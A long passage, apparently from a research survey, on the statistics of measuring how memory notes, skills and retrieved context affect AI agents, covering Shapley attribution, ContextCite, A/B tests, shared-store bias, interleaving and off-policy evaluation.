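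*Remember When It Matters* (2026) tests abstention more directly. Its memory agent can remind the main agent of something or stay silent. On τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks, this agent scored higher on average than a version that had to give a reminder at every step.

*When Does a Skill Add Value?* (2026) reconstructs its results from recorded runs. To decide whether to use a skill on a task, it averages the skill's measured gains on up to six similar tasks and uses the skill if the average is above zero. It then looks up how the agent did on the task with or without the skill, depending on the decision. The decision never uses the task's own runs, so a lucky run can't both affect the decision and be used to score it.

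*Learning When to Remember* (Iscan, 2026) reports a 62.5% "success" rate for a memory controller for coding agents, but no agent ran in the experiment. The experiment scored the controller's decisions on stored cases against fixed labels and counted safe refusals as successes. The controller rejected all 32 memories that looked relevant but were not, but a controller that always refused would have done the same. In a separate test of 56 cases, it refused every time, and 42.9% of those refusals were wrong.

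### Loading skills only where the agent struggles

The simplest selective rule has the scaffold leave a skill out if the agent already does well on the task without it, which requires no uplift model. Zhang and Long tested this on the public SkillsBench runs, which cover 1,531 pairings of an agent with a task, usually with three runs in each condition. Their cutoff rule loads the skill only if the agent's average score without it is below 80%. They also tried random forests, which combine many decision trees. The full versions predicted the skill's effect from the scaffold, features of the skill's files and the agent's score without the skill. A final rule chose whichever condition had scored better.

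They evaluated each rule in three ways. In a replay, they looked up the agent's average score in the condition the rule chose. They then shuffled the labels "with skill" and "without skill" among the runs in each pairing, which removes any real effect of the skill, and repeated the replay. Finally, they scored each decision on runs set aside beforehand, as in their check for harmful skills. The table shows the gain in percentage points over always loading the skill.

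| Rule | Replay | Shuffled labels | Held-out runs (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutoff at 80% | +2.65 | +3.5 | +0.02 (−0.85 to +0.90) |
| Forest aiming for the largest gain | +2.79 | +6.1 | −0.13 (−1.04 to +0.79) |
| Forest avoiding losses | +1.72 | +5.5 | −0.89 (−1.98 to +0.22) |
| Forest using only baseline score and scaffold | +0.67 | +5.3 | −1.43 (−2.68 to −0.17) |
| Better of the two conditions | +5.46 | +9.5 | −1.65 (−2.99 to −0.29) |

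In the replay, the cutoff and the two full forests gained 1.7 to 2.8 points. But they gained more, 3.5 to 6.1 points, when the skills had no effect, and none of them improved on held-out runs. The gains were probably smaller with the real labels because many skills help, and leaving those out hurts performance.

Zhang and Long explain the false gain with a simple example. Suppose an agent passes a task 70% of the time with or without the skill. The chance that it passes all three baseline runs is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34. When that happens, the cutoff rule leaves out the skill, and the replay records a score of 100% from the same three lucky runs. Otherwise the rule loads the skill, with an expected score of 70%. The average recorded score is therefore

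0.34 × 100% + 0.66 × 70% = 80%

The rule seems to gain about 10 points, although the agent will still pass 70% of new runs whatever the rule decides.

When an analyst selects cases because a noisy measurement came out high, the next measurement will usually be lower, because luck raised some of the scores. This is called regression to the mean. On tasks where the agent averaged at least 80% without the skill in the runs used for deciding, the skill seemed to lower its score by 20.8 points. On the held-out runs, the difference was 0.1 points (95% interval −4.9 to +4.7).

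Despite the held-out result for the cutoff, a team might use the rule to save tokens, because it left out the skill in about a fifth of the pairings with no measurable change in success.

The full forest was only slightly better at spotting harmful skills than a check of whether the agent ever scored above zero without the skill. The check works because a score of zero can't fall. Zhang and Long scored the forests by how often they rank a pairing with an apparent loss above one without, where guessing scores 0.50. The full forest scored 0.88, and the check scored 0.85. Among pairings where a loss was possible, the forest scored 0.62, and only 0.55 on tasks it had not seen in training.

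Zhang and Long recommend several safeguards for anyone testing a selective rule:

- Score its decisions on runs that played no part in fitting the rule or making the decisions.
- Repeat the whole analysis with shuffled labels, to see how large a gain it produces when there is no effect.
- Keep all the runs on a task together when splitting the data, so that the rule can't succeed by recognising tasks.
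- Judge the detection of harm only where the agent sometimes succeeds without the component.

More repeats also help. With 18 agent configurations and ten runs per condition instead of three, a study could reliably detect a loss of about 13 points on a task.

Selective loading may still help, because their test covered only a few fixed rules, with baseline scores from at most three runs. *Beyond Gain* uses a separate set of tasks to measure what a model can do without a skill, so a lucky run isn't counted twice. The billing company could similarly use one set of bugs to learn which kinds its memory helps with, then test the resulting rule on new bugs against always using memory and never using it.

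## Which items in the context produced the effect?

Once the billing company knows that its memory store helps, it will want to know which notes are responsible, so that it can delete the rest. The uplift of the whole store can't show this, because it measures only the difference between having all the notes and having none. The company has to vary individual notes, and the measured effect of each note depends on which other notes are in the context.

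### Removal, addition and the Shapley value

Let N be the full set of n notes, and let v(S) be the pass rate when the context contains only the notes in S. Leave-one-out removal takes a single note away from the full set:

removal effect of note i = v(N) − v(N without i)

A team can also start with an empty context and add one note:

addition effect of note i = v(i alone) − v(no notes)

Either method needs n + 1 conditions, one for each note and one for the starting point.

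Lloyd Shapley proposed a different measure in 1953, for sharing out the gains of a cooperative game. Add the notes one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the change in the pass rate when it enters. A note's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley Context Pruning*, give the standard formula, in which |S| is the number of notes in S:

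φᵢ = sum over all sets S without i of [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S with i) − v(S)]

The fraction is the probability that the notes in S, and no others, come before note i.

An exact calculation needs the pass rate for every subset, or 2ⁿ conditions. For ten notes, that is 1,024 conditions instead of 11. With 100 bugs and three runs per bug, the company would need 307,200 runs instead of 3,300. Chen and colleagues test fewer subsets by sampling random orders. Fifty orders of ten items still take up to 452 conditions, which is practical for them because a small network estimates v without running a language model. Another shortcut is to assume that documents act independently, but *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations* (2026) calls this unrealistic, because documents retrieved for the same query often overlap.

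### Two notes, two different stories

Suppose the agent's context can include two notes, and the agent passes 40% of the refund bugs with neither note and 80% with both. The notes might be redundant. For instance, both might explain how to start the database, so that either alone gives 80%. Or they might be complementary, with one explaining how to start the database and the other giving the password, so that either alone leaves the pass rate at 40%.

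| Notes | Pass rate with one note | Removal effect | Addition effect | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 80% | 0 each | 40 each | 20 each |
| Complementary | 40% | 40 each | 0 each | 20 each |

The notes together add 40 points in both cases. When they are redundant, the effects measured by removing each note in turn sum to 0 points, and those measured by adding each note on its own sum to 80. When they are complementary, removal gives a total of 80 and addition gives 0. Only the Shapley values sum to 40 in both cases.

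Behnam (2026), in *Top-k Retrieval Leaves Memory Value Undetermined*, splits the pass rate into a baseline, each note's own effect and a joint effect, which explains the equal Shapley values. The redundant notes have effects of 40 each and a joint effect of −40. The complementary notes have no effect of their own and a joint effect of +40. The Shapley value divides the joint effect equally, so each redundant note gets 40 − 20 = 20 and each complementary note gets 0 + 20 = 20. Addition leaves out the joint effect, while removal includes all of it in each note's value.

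For a developer who must delete one note, the removal effect is more useful than the Shapley value because it measures the loss from that deletion. Deleting a redundant note leaves the score unchanged, while deleting a complementary one lowers it by 40 points. The Shapley value is 20 points in both cases, so it overstates the first loss and understates the second.

But a removal effect of zero is permission to delete one note, not every note with a zero. Deleting both redundant notes would cost 40 points. The developer should measure again after each deletion, or test the planned set of deletions D directly:

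loss = v(N) − v(N without D)

Testing the notes in D together takes two conditions, however many notes there are. It can also detect small effects that add up. Twenty notes that each add half a point would look useless if tested individually in an experiment of ordinary size, but deleting all twenty could lower the score by 10 points.

Choosing the items that do best alone can also fail, because they may all supply the same thing. *Revisiting RAG Retrievers* (2026) found that the best combination of retrievers often included some that were weaker alone, such as BM25.

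The Shapley value is better suited to sharing credit, for example among the sources behind a search engine's answer. *MaxShapley* (2025) reduces the computation needed by having a model score how well each source supports each key point. These scores measure how well a source supports the answer, which can differ from how much it influenced the answer.

Chen and colleagues show that leave-one-out gives duplicated sentences almost no credit. This weakness matters only where duplicates exist, and on their benchmarks leave-one-out could be both faster and more effective than the Shapley value, which suffered from the noise of sampling orders. But a memory store that gains a few notes after every task will probably contain many near-duplicates.

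If the search always returns two notes together, their effects can't be separated, because any way of dividing the credit between them predicts the same results. Behnam therefore merges such notes and values them as one.

### ContextCite and what followed

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, reduced the number of trials by fitting a simple model to random removals. Their method starts from an answer that a language model has already given. It deletes a random selection of sentences from the context, computes how likely the model would be to give the same answer, and repeats this with other selections. It then fits the formula

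log-odds of the original answer ≈ b + sum of the weights of the sentences kept

The fitting procedure, LASSO, pushes most weights to zero, on the assumption that only a few sentences matter. In one example, 32 trials were enough for a context of 98 sentences. Each trial also takes little compute, because the model scores an existing answer instead of writing a new one. On two small models, ContextCite with 32 trials matched or beat leave-one-out and several other methods at predicting how removing sentences would change the probability of the answer.

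The formula has no term for joint effects. A linear model fitted to the pass rates in the refund example gives each note 20 points in both cases. For the redundant notes, it predicts that deleting one will lower the pass rate from 90% to 70%, but the rate stays at 80%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues check their predictions against new random removals, which can expose such errors.

For a developer, the bigger limitation is that the weights don't measure whether the model's answer was right. They measure how much each item contributed to that answer, so a misleading note that causes a wrong fix gets a high weight.

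Later methods mostly reduce the cost or model the interactions:

- *AttriBoT* (2024) approximates leave-one-out, partly by substituting a smaller model, which makes the results less faithful to the original model.
- *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) uses removals to learn which of the model's attention weights indicate influence, so that new answers need no removals of their own.
- *ProxySPEX* (2025) looks for redundant and synergistic combinations.
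- Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the number of model evaluations needed to estimate every removal effect can depend only on the accuracy required, however long the context is. The proof assumes that the output responds smoothly as parts of the context fade out. They tested the method on a model with a billion parameters, and it needs access to the model's internals.

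Another extension, *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026), tries to separate the influence of the context from that of the model's knowledge. Its version of ContextCite attributes an answer to the model's knowledge if no part of the context has a positive score. That rule would fail on redundant notes if applied to leave-one-out scores, because the notes all score zero even when the model needs one of them.

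Attribution is also harder for agents because they copy and summarise what they read. *Tokengeist* (Tang, Barke and Agarwal, 2026) gives the example of an airline agent that promises a full refund through the customer's travel insurance. Standard attribution points to the latest tool result, which confirms the cancellation but contains nothing about insurance. The agent had based the promise on the customer's health reason and an insurance record, which it had combined in an earlier message. Tokengeist therefore applies attribution again to each earlier message it finds, until it reaches the original source. On one set of customer-service conversations, this raised the share of original sources found from 18% to 87% on average. Language models produced the reference answers, so the scores measure agreement with those annotations, not with proven causes.

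To test a note's effect, the company has to withhold it before the agent reads it and run the rest of the task again. If the agent copies the note into its plan at step 4, deleting the note from the prompt at step 20 would leave the copy in the plan. Similarly, *TRACER* (2026) restores an agent's saved state, changes how much of one tool's output the agent keeps, and compares the continuations using the same random seeds. A model trained to predict these effects got the direction right 84% of the time.

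### Shapley values for stored memories

Some memory systems now rank their contents by Shapley value. *MemLens* (2026) values each memory by its contribution to answers that another model scores. In *Dual-Grained Agent Memory and Shapley Context Attribution for Multimodal Agentic Learner*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) run a model on training problems, once with each of several subsets of stored rules, and check its answers against the correct ones. They use the resulting values to decide which rules to retrieve for new problems. With Gemini 3 Flash, this raised accuracy by 0.6 to 2.1 points over ranking rules by similarity alone.

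That gain is small, and the values behind it are noisy. The system records a score of zero for any subset it hasn't tried, as if the model had failed. The total credit is still right, because the system always tries the full set and the empty set, but the split between rules depends partly on which subsets it drew. Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that a single run per subset can credit a rule for an unrelated change in the answer, so they average over many problems to reduce this noise.

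### Causal Memory Intervention

Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, uses the addition design to choose memories for each question. A search proposes candidates. For each one, a model answers with no memory, with that memory alone, and with an altered version of it. The method, Causal Memory Intervention, keeps the memory if two conditions hold:

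score with the memory − score with no memory > 0

score with the memory − score with the altered version ≥ 0

The model then answers the question using the memories that remain.

The benchmark has 87 questions based on LoCoMo's long conversations. Of its 491 memories, 89 are useful, 348 are irrelevant and 54 are harmful ones that Srivastava added to mislead the model. The task score combines fixed checks (70%) with a judging model's rating (30%), and an answer succeeds if it scores at least 0.7.

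| Method | Task score | Success rate | Poisoned-memory adoption | Memories per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal Memory Intervention | 0.846 | 81.6% | 0% | 0.9 |
| Reflection memory | 0.845 | 79.3% | 54.0% | 3.0 |
| Vector memory | 0.839 | 78.2% | 60.9% | 3.0 |
| Graph memory | 0.824 | 75.9% | 58.6% | 3.0 |
| No memory | 0.429 | 3.4% | 0% | 0 |

The new method succeeded on 71 questions, only slightly more than vector memory (69), which is an ordinary search by meaning, and reflection memory (68), which turns memories into lessons before searching them. The methods differed much more in how often they selected harmful memories. The adoption rates understate this difference because they count all 87 questions, although only 54 had a harmful memory. Vector memory selected the harmful memory in 53 of those 54 questions, and reflection memory in 47. Since their answers were still almost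 as good, the model seems to have ignored most of the harmful memories it received.

The selection step scores the model's answer in each of the two conditions against the correct answer, which an agent at work doesn't have. The method also uses the benchmark's labels to screen out harmful memories, so its perfect record on those memories is partly due to the labels. Srivastava acknowledges that a real system would have to predict the labels, but it would also need a substitute for the correct answer. The final test isn't independent of the selection, because when the method keeps one memory, the model answers from essentially the same material as in the trial that led to that memory's selection.

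The check with the altered version is also weaker than it sounds. Srivastava describes it as a test of whether the benefit is stable, but a memory passes even if altering it destroys its benefit, because the second difference is then large and positive.

The benchmark also can't show how the method handles complementary memories. It has 89 useful memories for 87 questions, so almost every question needs only one. If a question needed two, neither would help alone, and the method would reject both.

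The company could still use the procedure on old bugs, where its tests supply the correct result, and then check whether the selected notes help on new bugs. Liang and colleagues also apply evidence from past tasks to new ones, by learning values for whole sets of memories, and Behnam and Wang do so by randomising exposure to single memories.

### Deleting, replacing and moving

Deleting a note removes its content but also shortens the context and moves everything after the note. The move can matter by itself. In *Function Words as Statistical Cues for Language Learning* (2026), deleting words such as "the" and "of" from test sentences hurt language models more than masking them, which suggests the models used the words' positions. It is unclear whether moving whole notes has a comparable effect on a large model.

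Replacing the note with filler keeps the rest in place, but the filler can have an effect too. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose to delete text in *ContextCite*, and mention placeholders as an alternative. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), the experimenters replaced the stated answer at the end of worked maths solutions with the placeholder "Therefore. Let me verify this computation." Qwen 2.5-7B then gave an answer with the wrong sign on 94 of 100 problems.

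A useful control is a sham deletion, which removes a passage of similar length that lacks the answer. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) compared this with deleting the passage that seemed to matter. Deleting the important passage lowered the share of exactly correct answers by at least 73 percentage points, while the sham deletion made no detectable difference, so the act of deleting a passage doesn't explain the drop. The size of the drop isn't typical, because the experimenters had chosen 64 questions on which the passage had already appeared decisive.

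Deleting a note from the store is different from deleting it from the context. If the search always returns five notes and one of them is deleted from the store, the sixth-ranked note replaces it. A developer who plans to delete the note permanently should allow this replacement in the experiment, because it will also happen afterwards. To measure the note's own contribution, the developer should instead remove it from the context without replacing it and keep the other four notes fixed.

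## How can two versions be compared on live work?

The company's 100 old bugs may not resemble next month's, and a test suite can't show whether an engineer reverted a fix three weeks later. To measure the effect of memory on new bugs and on whether fixes last, the company has to flip a coin as each live bug arrives to decide whether the agent gets memory. The bugs handled without memory form a holdout.

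*Deconfounding Your Agent Experiments* (2026) describes a developer whose agent got a large context when it ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and a lean one when it ran on Claude Sonnet. All 14 Opus sessions were productive, compared with 3 of the 8 Sonnet sessions. But no Opus session had the lean context, so the whole difference could be due to the model. The developer changed the launch script to give a random 30% of Opus sessions the lean context and to log which context each session got.

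With 30 to 40 sessions a day, the developer expected a first clean comparison within a few days. If about half the sessions succeed, three days of data would reliably detect only differences of about 30 percentage points or more. Detecting a rise from 50% to 60% would take about 920 sessions, or nearly four weeks.

*Experimentation Is the Missing Evaluation Layer for Agent Memory* (Romitelli, 2026) describes a more elaborate system that tests changes to an agent's documents during real work. It assigns each session to an arm before the agent reads anything, and its database prevents a retried session from being counted twice. But it evaluates a change as soon as each arm has five outcomes. At that size, the result is significant only if all five sessions succeed in one arm and all five fail in the other. If a change raised the success rate from 50% to 60%, about 0.3% of experiments would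 give a significant result. Because the system then closes the experiment permanently, it would discard almost every useful change.

Detecting a change of that size takes about 388 sessions per arm when both success rates are uncertain. Romitelli calculates 194 per arm, which is the number needed to compare one group with a known success rate.

### Steps, tasks, engineers or repositories

The company could flip the coin for every step, every bug, every engineer or every repository.

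Choosing at every step whether memory is on or off gives the most assignments, but each run still has only one result. A note that the agent read at step 3 also stays in its context at step 4, so turning memory off at step 4 doesn't produce a step without memory. This design is better for measuring what the agent does next, such as whether its next command runs, than whether it fixes the bug.

Flipping a coin once per bug gives each bug one assignment and one result. Having the same engineer in both arms, which worries Romitelli, is an advantage as long as one task doesn't affect the next, because differences between engineers largely cancel out. However, an engineer who learns about the missing database from Monday's run with memory may mention it in Tuesday's bug report, which then helps the agent without memory. The company could avoid this by flipping once per engineer, or once per repository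 if the engineers share code.

Larger units make the estimate less precise, because bugs in the same repository tend to have similar results. With m bugs per repository and a correlation of ρ between the results of two bugs in the same one, the variance grows by a factor of

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Suppose the company has 800 bugs in 20 repositories, a pass rate near 50%, and a correlation of only 0.05 between results in the same repository. The correlation multiplies the variance by 2.95, which raises the standard error from 3.5 percentage points to 6.1.

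### Late results and early stopping

The most useful outcomes often arrive late. *LLM-Based Re-Ranking for Real Estate Search* (2026) reports an A/B test, a randomised comparison of two live versions. Between 7 April and 8 May 2026, half the users of a conversational property search saw results reordered by a language model, and the other half saw the original order. Reordering raised the click rate by 5.3% and the number of scheduled visits by 4.8%. Clicks and visits moved in the same direction here, but a company that measured only clicks wouldn't have known that.

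Comparing pass rates before all the results are in can make a faster version look less accurate. Suppose each arm has 50 easy bugs and 50 hard ones, and the agent passes 80% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones with or without memory. Memory only makes it finish the hard ones sooner. At the time of the analysis, the agent has finished all the easy bugs in both arms, but 40 hard bugs with memory and only 10 without. The pass rate is 48 out of 90 (53%) with memory and 42 out of 60 (70%) without, so memory looks 17 points worse even though it only saved time. The company should give every bug the same follow-up period, say 30 days from its arrival, and exclude from both arms any bug that hasn't yet completed that period.

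Checking the results repeatedly and stopping at the first significant one makes false alarms more likely. If memory has no effect, ten evenly spaced tests at the 5% level on the accumulating data give at least one false alarm about 19% of the time, and twenty about 25%. The effect measured at the stop will usually be exaggerated as well, because a test is more likely to reach significance when chance has inflated the effect. The company can fix the number of bugs in advance and test once. If it wants to check ten times, it can require a p-value below 0.005 each time, which is stricter than necessary but keeps the overall false alarm rate to at most 5%.

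False alarms can also accumulate, because the winner of one experiment usually becomes the baseline for the next. When a change wins by chance, the baseline moves and the apparent progress can't be reproduced. *AutoLR* (2026), a paper on a system that automates experiments on recommendation algorithms, calls this the "KEEP ratchet". Suppose the company tests ten useless changes, measures each effect with a standard error of 2 points, and keeps every change that scores above zero. It will keep about five, with an average measured gain of 1.6 points, and its records will show about 8 points of progress that never happened. Keeping a small share of tasks on the original setup throughout would expose this by letting the company compare the final setup directly with the first.

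### When both versions write to one store

The comparison also goes wrong if the two versions change each other's memory. In an example from *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory*, a new version wins by 4 points and the company gives it to everyone, but the gain fades within two weeks. During the test, both versions read and wrote the same notes. After the rollout, the new version had only its own notes to read, and it had never been tested with those alone.

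Write Y(version, store) for the pass rate of a version with a given store. Then:

what the company wants = Y(B, notes from B) − Y(A, notes from A)

what the test measures = Y(B, notes from both) − Y(A, notes from both)

*Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) studies the same problem in systems that learn from their users' behaviour, and calls it symbiosis bias. It reports signs of the bias in a large recommender system, from an experiment that randomised whole countries. The new algorithm promoted recently published content. Among the countries that kept the old algorithm, those with tastes similar to the treated countries' engaged more with the promoted content, apparently because the old algorithm had learned from the new one's data.

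The bias can make the worse version look better. Suppose version A of the billing company's agent investigates each bug thoroughly and writes careful notes, while version B only reads notes. Good notes raise the pass rate from 50% to 70%, but writing them takes so much effort that A's pass rate drops by 5 points.

| Version | Used for every bug | Used for half the bugs, with a shared store |
|---|---|---|
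| A: reads and writes notes | 65% | 65% |
| B: only reads notes | 50% | 70% |

This example assumes that half the bugs supply enough notes to keep the store useful. A's pass rate is 15 points higher than B's when each version runs alone, but B's is 5 points higher in the test because B benefits from A's notes without having to write any. If the company switches to B, no new notes are added, and the pass rate gradually falls to 50% as the old ones go out of date.

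Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, prove that the same reversal can happen with recommendation algorithms. An algorithm that always recommends whatever has done best so far can get stuck on a poor choice, so that its losses grow in proportion to the length of the experiment. If it shares data with an algorithm that keeps trying alternatives, its total losses stay below a fixed limit, and it appears to beat the algorithm whose exploration it relies on. The test still identifies the better algorithm when the other is worse because it explores too much.

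In the table, the split is even and the difference has the wrong sign. *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* is therefore too optimistic in claiming that an even split only makes a real difference smaller and noisier.

Li and colleagues suggest a way to detect such reversals. Companies often introduce a new version gradually, and if overall performance falls as the apparent winner gets more of the traffic, that version is probably the worse one. In the billing example, the overall pass rate is 67.5% when the versions split the bugs evenly, and it falls towards 50% as B's share grows.

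A test of memory against no memory has a milder form of the problem. If only the runs with memory write notes, the store grows half as fast as it would after a full rollout. If all runs write notes, it grows at the full rate, but half its notes come from an agent that worked without memory.

Besides notes, versions can affect each other through a shared cache of earlier answers, a shared summary of each user's preferences, or shared ratings that influence later searches. *The Agent A/B Test Whose Variants Quietly Shared Long-Term Memory* recommends logging which version wrote each item and reporting the fraction of reads in which one version received material the other wrote. A fraction close to zero shows that the separation worked for the stores the log covers.

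### Keeping the versions apart

The most direct remedy is to give each version its own store. Both stores can start as copies of the existing one, and each version then reads from and adds to only its own. However, each store then collects notes from fewer bugs. Brennan and colleagues point out that this can create a new bias if the versions get unequal shares of the bugs. If the new version gets 10% of the bugs, its store gains one note for every nine that the old version's store gains, and the new version may lose for that reason alone. They describe a solution from earlier work, which here would give 10% of the bugs to the new version and another 10% to the old version with a separate store. The remaining 80% would also go to the old version but be excluded from the comparison. At the end, the company must still decide which notes to keep.

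Freezing the store removes the interference completely. *AgenticSTS* (2026), a test of agents on long tasks, turned off all writing to memory and used the same saved copy of the stores throughout. This method measures how well each version uses existing notes, but not which version writes better ones. In the example, it would have measured only A's costs.

Randomising whole groups works when the agent mainly reads notes from the group it is working in. Notes about the billing code are of little use in the mobile app, so the company could randomly assign each repository to one version and give it a separate store. Each store then collects notes from all the bugs in its repository, which avoids the shortage of notes. This design loses precision, as described above, and a company with only three or four repositories can't use it at all.

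The company could also use a switchback design, giving version A every bug one week and version B every bug the next. The versions then can't affect each other at the same moment, but one week's version can still affect the next week's results. Li and colleagues give the example of a customer who sees a product under one algorithm and buys it after the switch to the other. Demand also changes for reasons unrelated to the algorithm, as when rain increases umbrella sales.

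Alternating between the two versions works poorly when they share a memory store, because the store carries information from one week to the next. A gap between the periods doesn't help, since the notes are still there afterwards. To keep the versions' notes separate, the scaffold would have to swap stores whenever it swapped versions. Alternation works better against influences that fade quickly, such as a cache that empties overnight.

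The company should group the weeks into pairs and flip a coin to decide which version runs first in each pair. A sign-flip test can't reach significance with only five pairs, so the experiment takes at least twelve weeks. With six pairs, the result is significant only if the same version wins all six.

### Team-draft interleaving

Search engines have a much faster way to compare two rankings. They show each user a merged list of results from both and record which ranker's results the user clicks. *How does clickthrough data reflect retrieval quality?* (Radlinski, Kurup and Joachims, 2008) introduced the team-draft version, in which the rankers take turns like captains picking teams. In each round, a coin flip decides which ranker picks first. Each ranker then adds its highest result that isn't yet in the merged list, and gets credit for any click on it.

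Suppose ranker A returns a, b, c and ranker B returns b, d, a. The coin lets A pick first in round one and B in round two:

| Round | First pick | Second pick |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A adds a | B adds b |
| 2 | B adds d, because b is already in the list | A adds c, because a and b are already in the list |

The user sees a, b, d, c. Clicks on a and c count for A, and clicks on b and d count for B. If the user clicks only d, B wins this search. Users tend to click results near the top, but each ranker is equally likely to pick first in every round, so clicks based only on position would favour neither ranker in the long run.

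The analyst then counts wins. If the rankers are equally good, each should win about half the searches that have a winner. *Continuous Online Evaluation of Recommendation Strategies in Social Science Academic Search* (2026) used this test to compare every pair among five systems that recommend research data, and applied Holm's correction for the number of pairs.

Radlinski and colleagues found that interleaving two rankers' results made it much easier to detect which ranker people preferred than showing each ranking to a different half of the users. *Testing rankers by interleaving search results* (2008), a summary of their paper, attributes this mainly to users finding it easier to choose between results than to reveal how good a single list is. Chapelle, Joachims and colleagues later added evidence from commercial search engines in *Large Scale Validation and Analysis of Interleaved Search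 Evaluation*. *Debiased balanced interleaving at Amazon Search* reports that, in ten experiments, a related merging method gave a 60-fold gain in sensitivity over A/B tests.

*Harnessing the Power of Interleaving and Counterfactual Evaluation for Airbnb Search Ranking* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) reports that interleaving at Airbnb needs about one-fiftieth of the traffic that an A/B test needs. In one check, the researchers deliberately damaged a ranker by moving a random listing to the top. An A/B test took weeks to detect the loss of bookings, while interleaving detected it with one day's data from a fraction of the traffic. Airbnb's version flips the coin once per search and gives no credit when both rankers would add the same listing next.

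Airbnb compared interleaving with A/B tests on 29 changes that had gone through both. The two methods gave the same direction of effect for 82% of the changes, and the correlation between the estimated sizes was 0.6. Some of the disagreement must be noise in the A/B tests, but Zhang and colleagues also describe a real conflict. One ranker moved some listings up to serve a second goal. The A/B test showed no change in the number of bookings, while interleaving showed a significant loss. Users booked as usual when they saw only the new ranking, but preferred the old ranker's listings when they saw both together.

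Interleaving is so sensitive partly because it can use bookings from people who would book something from either list. In an A/B test, those bookings don't show which list is better. Interleaving shows each user results from both lists, so a booking counts as a vote for one of them. It therefore measures which results people choose when they can see both, while an A/B test measures how many people book. Airbnb uses interleaving to select promising changes and still runs an A/B test before adopting one.

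### Would it work for an agent?

The billing company could compare two searches over its memory store in the same way. For each bug, the scaffold would merge the two lists of notes, and the company would credit the search that supplied the notes the agent used. No trial published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have done this with an agent, or with generated answers, and checked the winner against task success. The 2026 trial on research data relied on human users, and the property search trial was an ordinary A/B test. There are also good reasons to doubt that the method would carry over.

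An agent doesn't click on results, so the scaffold would have to use citations, which don't reliably show what an answer depended on, or ask another model to judge which notes the agent used. The coin flips remove the advantage of position, but a search that favours notes that repeat the bug report's wording could still collect more citations without helping more.

Agents may also visibly use memory entries too rarely for interleaving to be as fast as usual. In Xu and colleagues' coding runs, agents acted on so few entries that fewer than one run in eleven could have produced any credit for either version.

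A second difficulty is that a note's usefulness can depend on which other notes the agent sees. Suppose search A returns the two complementary notes from the previous section, one on starting the database and one with its password, while search B returns two irrelevant notes. If the context has room for only two notes, the merged list contains one from each search, so the agent never gets the pair and the interleaved runs show no advantage for A. Merging can also put an old refund amount next to the current one, even if neither search returned both. Web search has this problem too, as Airbnb found, but a person can skip a bad result more easily than an agent can recover from a missing password.

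Early notes can also affect later searches. If a note from A leads the agent to the right file at step 3, its next search query will be different, and B's results at step 10 will depend partly on A's note. The tests at the end give one result for the whole run, to which both searches contributed. Choosing one search at random for the entire run avoids this, but makes the comparison an ordinary A/B test.

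An agent can make up for a weak search, so a large difference between two lists of results may hardly affect its final answer. Unique's *Improving web search quality by switching to Brave or Perplexity* compares several search engines on the same questions. With only the short extracts that the engines returned, Perplexity scored 94.3% and Google Custom Search 59.3%. When a full assistant could rewrite the queries and open the pages, the scores were 93.3% and 88.0%, which reduced the gap from 35 points to about 5. This was an offline test by a software vendor, but it shows how crediting searches based on their first list of results could exaggerate the difference between them.

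Finally, interleaving can't show whether the better of two searches is still worse than no search, because without a search there are no results to add to the draft. This matters less on a travel site, where users can't book a listing they can't see, than for a coding agent, which can often fix a bug without notes.

Interleaving might still help to choose which search versions deserve a randomised experiment, as it does at Airbnb. To find out, someone would have to collect interleaving results and randomised comparisons of task success for the same pairs of versions, and see how often the two agree. If the agent shows its search results to an engineer, who chooses which documents to open, interleaving works as originally designed for that choice.

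### Running both versions on the same bug

Airbnb has another method that may suit agents better. For each search, both rankers produce a list, but the user sees only one complete list. The system then uses the hidden list to interpret the bookings. If both rankers put a booked listing in nearly the same place near the top, the booking is weak evidence of which ranker is better, and one of Airbnb's measures gives it a fifth of its usual weight. The combined measure needed about 15 times less traffic than an A/B test, and its correlation with A/B results over 30 experiments was 0.65. The method handles changes to a whole list better than interleaving does.

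It went wrong mainly when the two rankers shared live data about the user. A ranker that was better at using that data could benefit from interest that the other's results had generated, much as version B benefits from A's notes.

With a coding agent, the scaffold could run both versions on every live bug from identical copies of the code, test both fixes, and flip a coin to decide which one the engineer sees. The test results give a paired comparison on current work, and one of the versions can be the agent with no memory. If both have memory, each can write to its own store and still learn from every bug, so keeping the stores separate no longer halves the number of notes each one receives.

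Running both versions on each bug doubles the cost of running the agent. Outcomes that depend on the engineer, such as whether the fix survives a month, exist only for the fix the engineer saw, so the company still has to compare those between randomised groups. The two versions' stores of notes also don't stay completely independent, because both versions start the next bug from code that contains the chosen fix, and some notes will describe a fix that nobody merged. The method works only for tasks that the agent can finish in a sandbox, such as fixing a bug, and not for tasks like paying a refund, which the company can't do twice.

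## When can logged runs replace new experiments?

Live experiments take time, and running both versions on every bug doubles the cost. The billing company already has logs of every bug its agent has worked on. Off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate how a different rule for choosing context would have performed. The rule that chose the context in the logged runs is called the logging policy, and the rule being evaluated is the target policy. The method can work only if the logging policy sometimes made the choices that the target policy would make.

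### Reweighting the log

Inverse propensity weighting gives more weight to runs whose choice was rare in the log but is common under the target policy. Bhargava, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation from Logged Human Feedback*, use it to evaluate one language model from people's feedback on another model's answers. In the notation used so far, with n runs and a result Y for each, the estimate is

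estimated pass rate = (1/n) × sum over runs of weight × Y

weight = probability of the logged choice under the target policy / its propensity in the log

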